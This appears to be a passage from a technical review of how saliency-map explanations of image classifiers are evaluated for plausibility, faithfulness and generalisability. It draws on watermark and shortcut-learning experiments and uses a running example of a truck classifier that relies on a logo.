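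Jin and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from MRI scans with an AI's suggestions and rated the plausibility of its explanations from 0 to 10. The average rating was 6.45 for the 649 decisions that agreed with the AI and 3.82 for the 95 that disagreed. After adjusting for the difficulty of each case, they estimate that an explanation rated above 5 raised the rate of agreement from 77% to 94%. They interpret this to mean that plausible explanations make doctors more willing to accept the AI's answer.

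The estimate is probably weaker evidence of cause than Jin and colleagues suggest. They acknowledge that, because there were only two possible grades, the data can't separate doctors who followed the AI from those who would have chosen the same grade anyway. The effect may also run the other way, since a doctor who already agrees with a grade has good reason to like the map that comes with it.

If plausible explanations do increase acceptance, they might still improve decisions when the AI is better than the person. Jin and colleagues answer this with a small model. A person with accuracy $h$ either accepts the answer of a classifier with accuracy $m$ or relies on their own judgement. Let $f_r$ be the rate at which the person accepts right answers and $f_w$ the rate for wrong ones. If the person's own accuracy doesn't depend on whether the classifier is right, the accuracy of the two together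 is

$$t = m f_r + h\,\big[m(1-f_r) + (1-m)(1-f_w)\big]$$

The first term counts the right answers the person accepts, and the second counts the cases where the person overrules the classifier and is right. Suppose $m$ is 0.9 and $h$ is 0.8. If convincing maps lead the person to accept 90% of all answers, right or wrong, then $t$ is 0.89, below the classifier's own accuracy. If the person accepts 90% of the right answers but only half of the wrong ones, $t$ rises to 0.922. When $f_r$ and $f_w$ are equal, $t$ is a weighted average of $m$ and $h$ and can't exceed the larger of the two. Making every map more plausible raises both rates together, so at best it persuades the person to defer completely.

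Jin and colleagues admit that real collaboration is more complicated, because people may treat the AI's answer as one opinion among several. Their argument still implies that explanations help only if they are more convincing when the model is right than when it is wrong. A map that marks the same logo on trucks and cars fails this condition.

A study by Jin and colleagues also bears on the claim that plausible explanations indicate good predictions. They tested 16 explanation methods on five networks that graded brain tumours with an average accuracy of 89%. For each of 370 predictions, they measured plausibility as the share of the important features inside the tumour's outline. They call a plausible explanation of a wrong answer misleading, and they counted an explanation as misleading if its plausibility exceeded the network's probability for the correct grade by more than 0.75. The methods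 with higher average plausibility also gave more misleading explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

Much of that correlation is built into the measure. All 16 methods explained the same predictions, so only plausibility could make their counts differ, and a method that puts more weight on the tumour everywhere will almost inevitably have more maps over the threshold. The result suggests that the more plausible methods did not become much less plausible when the network was wrong. But a network can base its prediction on the tumour and still get the grade wrong, and then a faithful map has to mark the tumour. Jin and colleagues also point out that the 16 methods differed in faithfulness, which further limits what the result shows. Five methods with similar faithfulness showed the same tendency, but five are too few for a statistical test.

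The catalogue truck falls outside this definition because the classifier's answer is right. Jin and colleagues' separate argument about debugging does apply to it. They argue that developers who choose the method with the most plausible maps are more likely to hide whatever the model has wrongly learned. This is the stronger of their objections when it comes to spurious logos.

Jin and colleagues do leave plausibility one role, which is to help predict whether an answer is correct. An explanation could be useful in this way without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring every method to pass a test of faithfulness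 first.

Others still count plausibility among the properties of a good explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, includes it because explanations that fit people's expectations are easier to accept and interpret. Müller and colleagues add that a test of faithfulness doesn't show whether the marked regions mean anything to the person who has to use them, and that senseless maps can make people distrust a classifier that performs well. These are good reasons to measure how people react to a map, but they don't support choosing the map that people like best.

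### Using overlap to judge models

The remaining argument is that plausible explanations indicate that a model has learned good features. Jin and colleagues find this reasonable as a claim about models. Training a model to use the features that experts use can improve it, and its maps will then look more plausible. But they object to researchers crediting the explanation method for this improvement.

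*Explanation Alignment* avoids that mistake. Bang and colleagues keep the saliency method fixed and compare models, so a low overlap counts against the model. In their clearest experiment, they added a small coloured square to the top left corner of images of handwritten digits. They trained one network on images where each digit had its own square colour, and another on images where the square colours were random.

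| | Network trained with random colours | Network trained with matching colours |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, test images with matching colours | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Accuracy, test images with random colours | 98.1% | 46.1% |
| Brightest pixel on the digit | 69.9% | 4.8% |
| Brightest pixel on the square | 0.0% | 93.7% |

On test images with matching colours, the network that learned the shortcut is slightly more accurate. The pointing game reveals the shortcut on the same images, with a hit rate on the digit of 4.8%, against 69.9% for the other network. It doesn't require anyone to guess in advance that colour is the problem or to build a second test set without the colour cue. That would help a developer who has only catalogue photos.

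The experiment works because the square lies outside the digit, where Bang and colleagues say they put it so that the two could be told apart in the maps. A logo on a truck's door would lie inside the marked area and count as a hit. The scores also need a comparison model, because even the maps for the network with no shortcut missed the digit on about 30% of the images, though they never pointed to the square. The gradient maps may be noisy, or the network may have used the gaps beside the strokes, which are good evidence for telling a 3 from an 8.

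A narrower mark can expose a shortcut on the object itself. In a second experiment, Bang and colleagues trained a classifier to detect smiles in celebrity photos in which hair colour was a spurious cue. Their human mark was the area around the mouth, which excludes the hair even though hair is part of the person. They report that their scores revealed the bias. If the mark for a truck covered only the load bed, the map of the door logo would score zero. Someone drawing that mark would have to know which parts of a truck are valid evidence, but wouldn't have to suspect the logo.

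Bang and colleagues also studied how their scores behave across 195 ImageNet classifiers, using ImageNet's boxes around objects. This is valuable for comparing architectures and saliency methods, but boxes are poorly suited to finding shortcuts such as logos. The watermark on ImageNet's carton photos usually runs across the centre, so much of it probably falls inside the box. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, notes in its online guide to evaluation metrics that comparisons with human marks assume an accurate model uses the intended evidence. That assumption fails for the catalogue classifier, and a box around the truck would not reveal the failure.

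*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) avoids the problem of location by rating named concepts instead of pixels. An explanation is fully plausible only if the concepts it gives in favour of an answer are relevant and those it gives against the answer are not. Most explanations were closer to plausible than implausible, but a significant proportion mixed relevant and spurious concepts. CLIP generally had the highest share of plausible explanations and VGG the lowest. Such a rating could identify the logo on the door as spurious, but only if "logo" is among the concepts and the person judging its relevance doesn't consider it part of a truck.

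### Object outlines as a standard for maps

In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad (2025) judge explanation methods by object outlines. They study systems that learn to trace objects in photos without hand-drawn outlines. Developers often use saliency maps as rough substitutes for those outlines, but Somani and Prasad argue that the maps are not reliable enough for this. On Pascal VOC 2012, a later edition of the benchmark with the horse photos, the average IoU with the true outline was 0.70 for Grad-CAM, 0.46 for LIME and 0.40 for KernelSHAP, another method that hides parts of the image.

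They also report coverage, the share of the object that the map marks, and spill, the share of the map that lies outside the object. Both measures use outlines from SAM2, a model that traces objects automatically. Grad-CAM covered only 50–60% of the object on average. IoU cannot exceed coverage when both use the same map and outline, so the IoU of 0.70 must come from a different outline or threshold. These scores evidently depend on choices unrelated to the classifier.

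Coverage and spill are the right measures for drafting outlines, but not for explaining a classifier. Somani and Prasad accept that a map may faithfully reflect the model's logic and still fit the object poorly. Yet their list of failures includes maps that mark a perch or foliage instead of a bird, where they suspect that the classifier itself relied on the background. Such a map would be a bad draft of the bird's outline, but it would be very useful as a warning about the classifier. The accurate map of the truck's logo has a spill of zero and a coverage of 5%, so by these measures its only fault is that it leaves out the rest of the truck.

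Somani and Prasad suggest treating agreement between methods as a sign of stability when there is no true explanation to compare with. If different methods mark the same region, it is probably meaningful. This may help filter out the quirks of a single method. They found many such quirks, with the IoU between Grad-CAM and LIME on the same photo often below 0.4. But if the classifier does rely on the logo, good methods should all mark it.

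## Faithfulness, or whether a highlighted logo was used by the model

If several saliency methods mark the logo on the catalogue truck, their agreement is evidence about the classifier only if they mark the logo because the classifier relies on it. A pale logo on a dark door is one of the brightest and sharpest things in the photo, so a method that favours bright, sharp regions would mark it whatever the classifier had learned.

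Painting over the logo is the obvious way to test whether the map is faithful to the model. Researchers have developed several measures from this idea, but Sarpong and Commey point out that they are not equivalent. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score after removing the features that the map ranks highest, and sufficiency is the drop when only those features remain. Suppose either a logo or a load bed is enough for the classifier to predict "truck". Painting over the logo then changes the score little, which makes the logo seem unimportant, but a photo showing only the logo still scores high. Another measure checks whether the pixel scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the photo and for a baseline image. A method designed to meet this condition passes automatically, even if it assigns the scores to the wrong pixels.

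People who look for shortcuts in saliency maps often skip such tests. They reason that the map marks the logo, so the classifier relies on it. The strength of that inference depends on a ratio like the one that measured the logo's value as evidence for a truck:

$$\frac{P(\text{map marks the logo}\mid\text{model relies on it})}{P(\text{map marks the logo}\mid\text{model does not rely on it})}$$

If a saliency map marks the logo 95% of the time when the model relies on it and 5% of the time when the model does not, the ratio of the two rates is 19 and a marked logo is strong evidence that the model used it. If the second rate, the false alarm rate, is 90%, the ratio is 1.06 and the map is nearly worthless as evidence. Measuring the false alarm rate requires a model that is known not to rely on the cue.

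### A watermark on cats and dogs

An experiment published in February 2026 makes this comparison. The researchers took 9,600 photos, half of cats and half of dogs, and designed a translucent watermark with a Q-shaped logo and a line of text. They trained small convolutional networks in three settings. In the confounded setting, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In the balanced setting, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, and in the third setting no photo did. They used five random splits of the data and trained five networks on each.

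The table shows how well the networks' scores separated dogs from cats, measured as AUC, when the watermark's position varied from photo to photo.

| Training setting | AUC, confounded test photos | AUC, balanced test photos | AUC, no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.918 | 0.793 | 0.869 |
| Balanced | 0.880 | 0.878 | 0.888 |
| No watermarks | 0.836 | 0.850 | 0.897 |

The confounded networks had clearly learned the shortcut, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark no longer indicated a dog. The balanced networks did about equally well on all three test sets.

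To see whether saliency maps reflect this difference, the researchers made two copies of every test photo, one with the watermark and one without, and computed the relative importance on the watermark (RIW):

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{mean importance of the pixels in the watermark area}}{\text{mean importance of all pixels in the image}}$$

Importance here is the absolute value of a pixel's score. The watermark covers 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or 12%, so an RIW of 2 means it receives about 24% of the total importance.

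They tested five methods. Two were integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP, a close relative that adds random sampling. Two were variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) called LRP-ε and LRP-αβ, the latter of which treats positive and negative contributions separately. The fifth was deconvolution, an early method that projects a network's activity back to the pixels. These are the average RIW values for dog photos with the watermark in a fixed place:

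| Method | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Networks trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| LRP-ε | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |

On the copies without the watermark, the same area scored between 0.97 and 1.24. So every method highlighted the watermark for every kind of network, and the highest values came from networks trained without any watermarks. The presence of the watermark in the test photo explained 45% to 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method, while the training setting (confounded or balanced) explained only 2% to 3%.

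### Brightness and edges

The researchers conclude that the maps mostly reflect visual prominence. For comparison, they applied a Laplacian filter to the photos. This simple edge detector adds up a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel itself. Its RIW was 1.58 for dogs and 1.79 for cats, close to the values for the balanced networks.

They also repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 1 stood for the darkest shade and 0 for the brightest. The pictures stayed the same, and the networks learned the task and the shortcut about as well as before, but the maps changed considerably. Adding the watermark now lowered the importance of its area in all three settings for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, and in two for integrated gradients. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more importance, which suggests that they respond more to edges than to brightness.

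The baseline probably explains much of the reversal for integrated gradients. An all-zero baseline is normally a black image, but it is a white one when pixel values are inverted. A pale watermark barely differs from white, so its pixels then get low scores. The map therefore shows importance relative to a particular baseline, which a viewer who sees a red patch on a logo is unlikely to have in mind.

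A further experiment changed the lightness of whole pictures in a set of 30,000 photos, which networks had to classify as animals or vehicles. In the confounded setting, the researchers darkened half of the animal photos and lightened half of the vehicle photos. In the balanced setting, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. Networks trained in the confounded setting had an AUC of 0.97 on confounded photos and 0.64 on balanced ones, so they relied heavily on lightness. Yet four of the five methods gave the lightness values more importance in bright photos and less in dark ones, however the networks had been trained. Only deconvolution behaved as a faithful method should. It showed no such pattern for the balanced networks or for those trained on unaltered lightness, and for the confounded networks it gave lightness more importance in both darkened and lightened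 photos. However, deconvolution failed the watermark test.

### How much the maps still reveal

The 3% figure understates how much the maps reveal about the networks. Half of the photos in that calculation have no watermark, and the large gap between photos with and without one accounts for most of the variation. Among dog photos with the watermark, the published averages and standard errors imply that whether training was confounded or balanced explains roughly 10% to 30% of the variation, depending on the method.

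That is still too little to diagnose a model from a single map. The researchers single out LRP-αβ as the method whose maps differ noticeably between the confounded and balanced networks. Suppose a viewer counts the watermark as highlighted when its RIW is above 1.5. If the values follow a bell curve, this happens on about 93% of watermarked dog photos for the confounded networks and 65% for the balanced ones, or only 1.4 times as often. For the networks trained without watermarks, the rate is 98%. Maps from a single network would probably vary even more, because each value here is an average over five networks.

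Over hundreds of photos, however, the difference between the confounded and balanced networks is far too consistent to be chance, so a developer who has both kinds of model can learn something from average maps. But the control model has to have seen the cue in training, because the maps show less importance on the watermark for the confounded networks, which had learned the shortcut, than for networks trained without watermarks.

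The maps of the networks trained without watermarks are also not obviously wrong. These networks' AUC fell from 0.897 to 0.850 when half of the test photos had a watermark, so the unfamiliar mark influenced their predictions, and a faithful map might well show it. The balanced networks are a more informative comparison, because the watermark barely affected their performance.

Taking absolute values may also hide a difference between the networks, because LRP and integrated gradients can give negative scores. If one half of a watermark scores +3 and the other half −3, its net contribution is zero, but RIW counts it as 6. The watermark might get mostly positive scores in a network that treats it as evidence of a dog, and a mixture in a balanced network. The experiment cannot show whether signed scores would distinguish the two networks. Someone viewing a map that shows only the strength of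 the scores, not their sign, has the same problem.

The experiment used small networks with three convolutional layers and did not test Grad-CAM or methods that hide parts of the photo, such as RISE and LIME. Those masking methods should give little importance to a bright region that the classifier ignores, apart from random noise and artifacts the mask adds to the picture.

### Features that only remove noise

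A balanced network might also use the watermark for something other than guessing the label, such as working out what the pixels underneath would look like without it. A feature that is unrelated to the label but improves predictions in this way is a suppressor variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives the simplest case, which is easy to adapt to vehicles.

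Let $x_1$ be the brightness of the rear of the vehicle, which is the sum of a vehicle term (+1 for a truck, −1 for a car) and a light term (+2 in sunshine, −2 in shade). Let $x_2$ be the brightness of the road, which depends only on the light.

| Photo | $x_1$ (vehicle) | $x_2$ (road) | $x_1 - x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck in sunshine | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Truck in shade | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Car in sunshine | 1 | 2 | −1 |
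| Car in shade | −3 | −2 | −1 |

The road is equally bright for trucks and cars, so its brightness alone doesn't distinguish them. No cut-off on $x_1$ alone classifies more than three of the four photos correctly. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ classifies all four correctly, because subtracting the road's brightness cancels the effect of the light.

The gradient of this score is 1 for the vehicle and −1 for the road, so a map of absolute gradients marks both equally. A removal test supports the map, because the model gets only two photos right if one deletes $x_2$ and keeps the cut-off at zero. Wilming and colleagues derive similar results for a more general case with random noise. The best weight on the suppressor is then $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times the weight on the informative feature, where $c$ is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of that noise.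 If $c$ is 0.8 and the informative feature is four times as noisy as the suppressor, the suppressor's weight is 3.2 times as large, in absolute value, as that of the feature that carries all the information.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that such cases call into question what it means for a model to use a feature. When the sun comes out, the vehicle and the road both become brighter and the model's score stays the same, but editing only the road in the photo changes the score. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model's decision from its statistical relation to the label. A map that marks the road correctly shows influence, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model has learned to associate bright roads with trucks.

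Haufe and colleagues propose that an explanation method should give importance only to features that are statistically associated with the label. In their medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure and not on age, but a good model may still use age because normal blood pressure changes with age. Their requirement would stop a map from presenting age as a sign of the disease. It would not separate shortcuts from valid features, since a logo that appears on 90% of catalogue trucks and 10% of catalogue cars is also associated with the label.

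Pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, is one method that meets the requirement in the simple examples. In the table, the covariance is 1 for the vehicle and 0 for the road. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the idea to non-linear models, using training data similar to the image being explained. But Pattern can also produce a false positive by marking a logo that the classifier does not use. Suppose a classifier uses only load beds and gives every catalogue truck a score of +1 and every catalogue car −1. The logo, coded as 1 or 0, then has a covariance of 0.4 with the output because most of the trucks have it.

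Suppression cannot explain the main result of the cat-and-dog experiment. Networks trained without watermarks could not have learned to subtract one, yet their maps gave it the most importance.

### The white square in the corner

Birchfield's experiment with a planted white square is much more favourable to saliency maps. It measures how often a map's highest-scoring point falls inside the 5 by 5 pixel corner region where the square is placed. That region covers about 2.4% of the image, so random maps would rarely hit it.

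| Network and test photos | Plain gradient | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Control, with the square | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square, with the square | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the square, without it | 56% | 92% |

Both methods found the shortcut, and neither gave a false positive for the control network. A pure white square is about as prominent as anything in a small photo can be, so prominence alone evidently does not determine where a map peaks.

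However, the control network was trained on images without the square. A stricter control would be a network trained with the square on half of the cats and half of the automobiles, so that the square was present in training but did not help distinguish the two classes. Birchfield does not include this control. In the cat-and-dog experiment, this kind of network produced the maps most similar to those of the networks with the shortcut.

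The two experiments differ in other ways that could account for the opposite results. The square was on every automobile and no cat, a much stronger link than the 80% against 20% in the other experiment. The plain gradient also does not multiply by pixel values, so it lacks the direct preference for bright pixels that integrated gradients can have. The location of the peak is also a different measure from average importance, since a watermark can receive 24% of the total while the brightest point lies on the dog's face. The researchers in the cat-and-dog experiment acknowledge that the animals may sometimes have received at least as much importance as the watermark. Birchfield's evidence is also more limited, because it comes from one network of each kind, in a textbook that an AI model largely wrote, though anyone can run the code.

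The results on photos without the square are harder to interpret. A network that has learned the shortcut treats a missing square as evidence for "cat", so a map that marks the empty corner could be faithful. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that had learned a coloured patch as a shortcut for telling sheep from cows, and often misclassified sheep as cows when the patch was missing. For one such photo, however, Grad-CAM mainly marked the sheep, so nothing in the map pointed to the missing patch.

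Other evidence on Grad-CAM is mixed. *FedXCrop* (2026), a paper about detecting crop diseases, tests whether maps change when random numbers replace a network's learned weights. On 40 photos of apple leaves, randomising the final classifier reduced the rank correlation between old and new Grad-CAM maps to 0.39, and randomising most of the network reduced it to below 0.2. For SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a photo, the correlation was still 0.81 after randomising the classifier and the last block of layers. Grad-CAM therefore depends more than SmoothGrad on what the network has learned, at least in its upper layers. But a map that depends on the weights can still be wrong about which parts of the photo matter.

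*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) compares Grad-CAM with a more direct measurement in transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. It masks patches to measure their influence, and concludes that Grad-CAM is not a suitable substitute for this when looking for spurious cues. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (2026) shows that class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM, can miss a classifier's reliance on the background. The maps concentrated strongly on the object, but swapping the background changed about 74% of the classifiers' answers, and the classifiers' accuracy on a balanced test was no better than chance. A classifier may therefore rely on a truck's logo even if the map does not highlight it.

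### The case for layer-wise relevance propagation

The cat-and-dog experiment partly challenges the best-known success of LRP, the discovery that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's tag. If LRP marks prominent text for any network, the map alone was weak evidence that the classifier used the tag. But the cut-and-paste tests by Lapuschkin and colleagues show that the classifier did use it, though not that it used the tag more than other cues.

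Lapuschkin and colleagues also report a case that visual prominence explains less well. They grouped the LRP maps of their deep network by similarity and found that it partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding added at the borders to make photos square. In aeroplane photos the padding was mostly plain blue, with no edges for a saliency method to highlight, though a bright sky can still have high pixel values. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output. Nobody had noticed this when looking through the maps one by one.

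LRP's developers do not appear to have answered the cat-and-dog experiment directly. A month before the experiment appeared, Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Software for dataset-wide XAI* that LRP explains individual predictions well if people use it "to its full potential". One possible reply, then, is that the experiment did not do this because it used standard settings. The researchers who ran it defend those settings. For LRP-αβ, they match the ones Lapuschkin and colleagues used for similar networks. The researchers add that tuning a method until it marks the expected object requires knowing the right answer in advance, and makes the method less likely to reveal anything unexpected.

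Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, still credit LRP and similar methods with "formal faithfulness". Their method describes an image as a combination of predefined elements, such as short strokes at various angles, and attributes the prediction to those elements. With LRP, it computes ordinary pixel scores and then divides them among the elements, so a preference for bright pixels could carry over. They also remove suspect elements from the input to stop a classifier from using a shortcut. Like cutting out the horse tag, this provides evidence that does not depend on the map.

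Comparing maps between models could cancel some of the effect of prominence, because a bright logo is equally bright for every model. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) compare three models: the one under test, one trained on the same task with balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected cue. They divide the images into regions, rank the regions by importance for each model over the whole test set, and check whether the tested model's ranking resembles the cue predictor's more than expected under balanced training. In their experiments on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans, the scores varied with how strongly the cue was associated with the label in training. To use this method on the truck classifier, the developer would need photos labelled for the logo, and would therefore have to suspect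 the logo already.

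## Whether an explanation holds beyond the images it came from

If the map of the catalogue truck is faithful, it shows that the classifier used the logo on that one photo. Whether the explanation also "generalises" depends on the meaning of the word, which researchers use in at least three ways.

| What might generalise | What changes | What stays the same | The truck logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature's link to the label | The source of the photos | The feature | Fails on the street |
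| The map of a particular photo | The training data | The photo and the training procedure | Depends on how one splits the data |
| The account of how the model decides | The photos | The model | Holds wherever the model uses the logo |

A developer can check the logo's validity, meaning whether it predicts the label elsewhere, by counting labelled photos, without making any saliency maps. Retraining and new photos raise separate questions, and researchers have built separate measures for them.

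### Retraining on other parts of the data

Fel and colleagues apply algorithmic stability, an idea from learning theory, to saliency maps. *Sparks of Explainability* defines a training procedure as stable if changing one training example barely changes the resulting model's loss on any input. If a model recognises the panda in a photo by the dark patches around its eyes, many other training photos show the same patches, so a model trained without this photo should give nearly the same map of it. A large change suggests that the original map depended on something peculiar to the photo.

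They compare only maps of the same photo. Maps of different photos can have the same bright region even when the model responded to different features there. If a feature appears in a different place in each photo, the maps differ even though the model uses the same strategy.

Retraining a model once for every photo would take too long, so they work with larger parts of the data:

1. Split the data at random into equal parts, called folds. Fel and colleagues use five.
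2. For each fold, train a model on everything outside it. The five models should have similar accuracy.
3. Take a photo from one fold and make a map of it with each model. One of the models has never seen the photo, and the other four trained on it.
4. Measure the distance between the first model's map and each of the others as $\delta = 1 - |\rho|$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation of the pixel scores. Identical rankings give 0 and unrelated rankings give 1.
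5. Put the distance in a set $S^{=}$ if both models classified the photo correctly, and in a set $S^{\neq}$ if only one did. Discard it if both were wrong.

Mean generalisability (MeGe) turns the average distance in $S^{=}$ into a score that is higher when the maps agree:

$$\text{MeGe} = \left(1 + \frac{1}{|S^{=}|}\sum_{\delta \in S^{=}} \delta\right)^{-1}$$

If $S^{=}$ contains the distances 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, their average is 0.3 and MeGe is 1/1.3, or about 0.77.

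High agreement is easy to get with a bad method. An edge detector draws the same picture whichever model it is supposed to explain, so its MeGe is a perfect 1. Relative consistency (ReCo) guards against this by checking whether maps differ more when the models disagree about the answer. With $S$ for the two sets together, it looks for the threshold $\gamma$ that best separates them:

$$\text{ReCo} = \max_{\gamma}\left[\frac{|\{\delta \in S^{=}: \delta \le \gamma\}|}{|\{\delta \in S: \delta \le \gamma\}|} + \frac{|\{\delta \in S^{\neq}: \delta > \gamma\}|}{|\{\delta \in S: \delta > \gamma\}|} - 1\right]$$

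Suppose $S^{\neq}$ contains the distances 0.35 and 0.7. With a threshold of 0.4, three of the four distances at or below it come from $S^{=}$, and the only one above it comes from $S^{\neq}$. That gives 0.75 + 1 − 1 = 0.75, and no other threshold gives a higher value. For the edge detector, every distance is zero, so no threshold can separate the two sets.

Fel and colleagues tested the measures on several datasets, including 50 classes from ImageNet. In the table, fidelity is the correlation between the importance a map gives to a random set of pixels and the drop in the model's score when those pixels are blanked out.

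| Method | Fidelity | MeGe | ReCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| RISE | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

RISE did best on all three. The order of the methods is probably more reliable than the figures. A distance between 0 and 1 can't produce a MeGe below 0.5, so the two lowest values must come from a different scaling.

Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values raised MeGe from 0.40 to 0.50, but Fel and colleagues don't count this as an improvement, because it puts the same photo into both maps and so makes them more alike whatever the models have learned. A bright logo would raise the score in the same way.

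The best argument for using MeGe and ReCo in addition to fidelity is that both scores fell as the networks were increasingly damaged with noise or wrong labels, while fidelity hardly changed.

Some kinds of network also score better than others. The output of a 1-Lipschitz network can't change by more than its input does. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, such networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones, but ReCo rose from 0.15 to 0.81 for the plain gradient and from 0.52 to 0.84 for RISE. Grad-CAM barely improved (0.64 to 0.67), and its variant Grad-CAM++ got worse (0.49 to 0.24). MeGe also rose for every method except Grad-CAM++. However, the constraint limits how sharply a network responds to its input and doesn't control which features it responds to, so a 1-Lipschitz truck classifier could still produce very stable maps of the logo.

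### Random folds and folds split by source

The truck example exposes a weakness in both measures. The argument here is an inference from their definitions, not a published result.

If the developer splits the 2,000 photos into five random folds, each model trains on about 1,600 photos. About 800 of them show the logo, and about 560 of those are trucks. The logo correctly indicates a truck about 70% of the time in every training set, so if one model learns this shortcut, the others probably will too. All five maps of the catalogue truck would then mark the logo, and MeGe would be high even though the models rely on a spurious cue.

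Discarding the photos that both models get wrong makes the problem worse. Five models that answered "truck" whenever they detected a logo, and "car" otherwise, would all be wrong on the same 600 photos, which are the cars with the logo and the trucks without it. Those photos could expose the shortcut, but neither measure would use them.

ReCo doesn't solve this problem. One model might misclassify a catalogue car because of its logo while another classifies it correctly by its shape. Their maps would differ, as ReCo requires, so the score could be high even though most of the models rely on the logo most of the time.

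*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes the same problem for accuracy. Delzer and Bender deliberately left the spurious correlation in the validation data, as a developer with limited data would have to. Choosing between models became unreliable because so few photos broke the correlation.

A much harder test would split the folds by source, so that one model trains on the catalogue and another on the street photos. If the catalogue model's map marked the logo and the street model's map of the same truck marked the load bed, the distance between the maps might be 0.8, and an average distance of 0.8 would lower MeGe to 0.56. Invariant risk minimisation, which Delzer and Bender review, uses a similar split during training. It is meant to make a model use only features that remain stable across subsets of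 the data from different sources.

A low score would still not prove that the logo was responsible, because street photos also differ from catalogue photos in background, lighting and camera angle. The two models may also differ in accuracy, while the procedure of Fel and colleagues assumes they are equally accurate. Comparing the result with random folds of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from the change of source, and the maps might show which region became less important.

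A high score also does not rule out the logo as a shortcut. If the second source is another dealer with similar stock, both models can learn the same shortcut. A saliency method that marks any bright logo will also mark it for the street model.

### Predicting the map of a new image

Tan (2023), in *The Generalizability of Explanations*, uses "generalise" in yet another sense. Tan trains an autoencoder to turn each photo into its saliency map. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and builds a new image from them. It can predict the maps of photos it has not seen only if the explanation method follows some rule that carries over from one photo to the next, because it cannot learn to predict erratic maps.

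Here too, a useless method can get a high score. If every map marks the same pixel, the autoencoder will learn this "simple rule" at once. Tan therefore multiplies the learnability score by a second score, which is higher when the predicted maps are more alike within a class than between classes.

On handwritten digits, LIME scored 0.03 when it used only 10 masked copies of each image and 0.54 when it used 500, as one would expect of a method that depends on random sampling. The plain gradient scored 0.24, layer-wise relevance propagation 0.20 and random maps 0.02.

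SmoothGrad raised the plain gradient's score from 0.24 to 0.51, but in the ImageNet experiment by Fel and colleagues it had a lower MeGe than the plain gradient. The datasets and networks differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest the two tests measure different things. Averaging over noisy copies can make maps smoother and easier to predict without making the maps from separately trained models more alike.

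Tan's test would probably favour a shortcut, because a watermark that appears only on one class, always in the same corner, produces maps that are easy to predict and different from those of other classes.

### Finding groups of similar maps

An explanation of how a trained model classified one truck may not describe what the same model does with other trucks. Nobody can compare thousands of maps by eye to check this, so researchers analyse them together. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the horse tag and the aeroplane padding this way, using a method they call Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy).

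Anders, Marinč and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis*, scaled the method up to ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each class, they made a map for each of the roughly 1,300 training photos and linked it to the ten most similar maps, comparing them pixel by pixel. From these links they computed a matrix called the graph Laplacian. If the maps fall into almost separate groups, the matrix has one eigenvalue near zero for each group, then a jump to larger eigenvalues. A standard clustering algorithm then assigns the maps to groups, and a person looks at the photos in each group to see what they have in common.

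To avoid inspecting every class, they ranked the classes by how clearly their groups separate. "Laptop" came first by a wide margin because it contains a set of computer-rendered laptops in identical poses. A clear group is worth a closer look, but it may have nothing to do with a logo or watermark.

One of the groups contained photos of garbage trucks with a yellow watermark in the bottom left corner, and the maps consistently marked this watermark. Anders and colleagues retrained the network on the garbage truck class and four others, once with the original photos and once with the watermark added to every training photo, so that it no longer indicated any class.

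| Training photos | Original test photos | Test photos with the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% right | 96.4% right |
| Watermark on all | 99.8% right | 99.8% right |

There were only 250 test photos, so these gaps amount to between four and nine photos. The maps support the same conclusion, though, because in the network trained with the watermark on every photo, the highlighted region gradually moved from the watermark to the truck's container.

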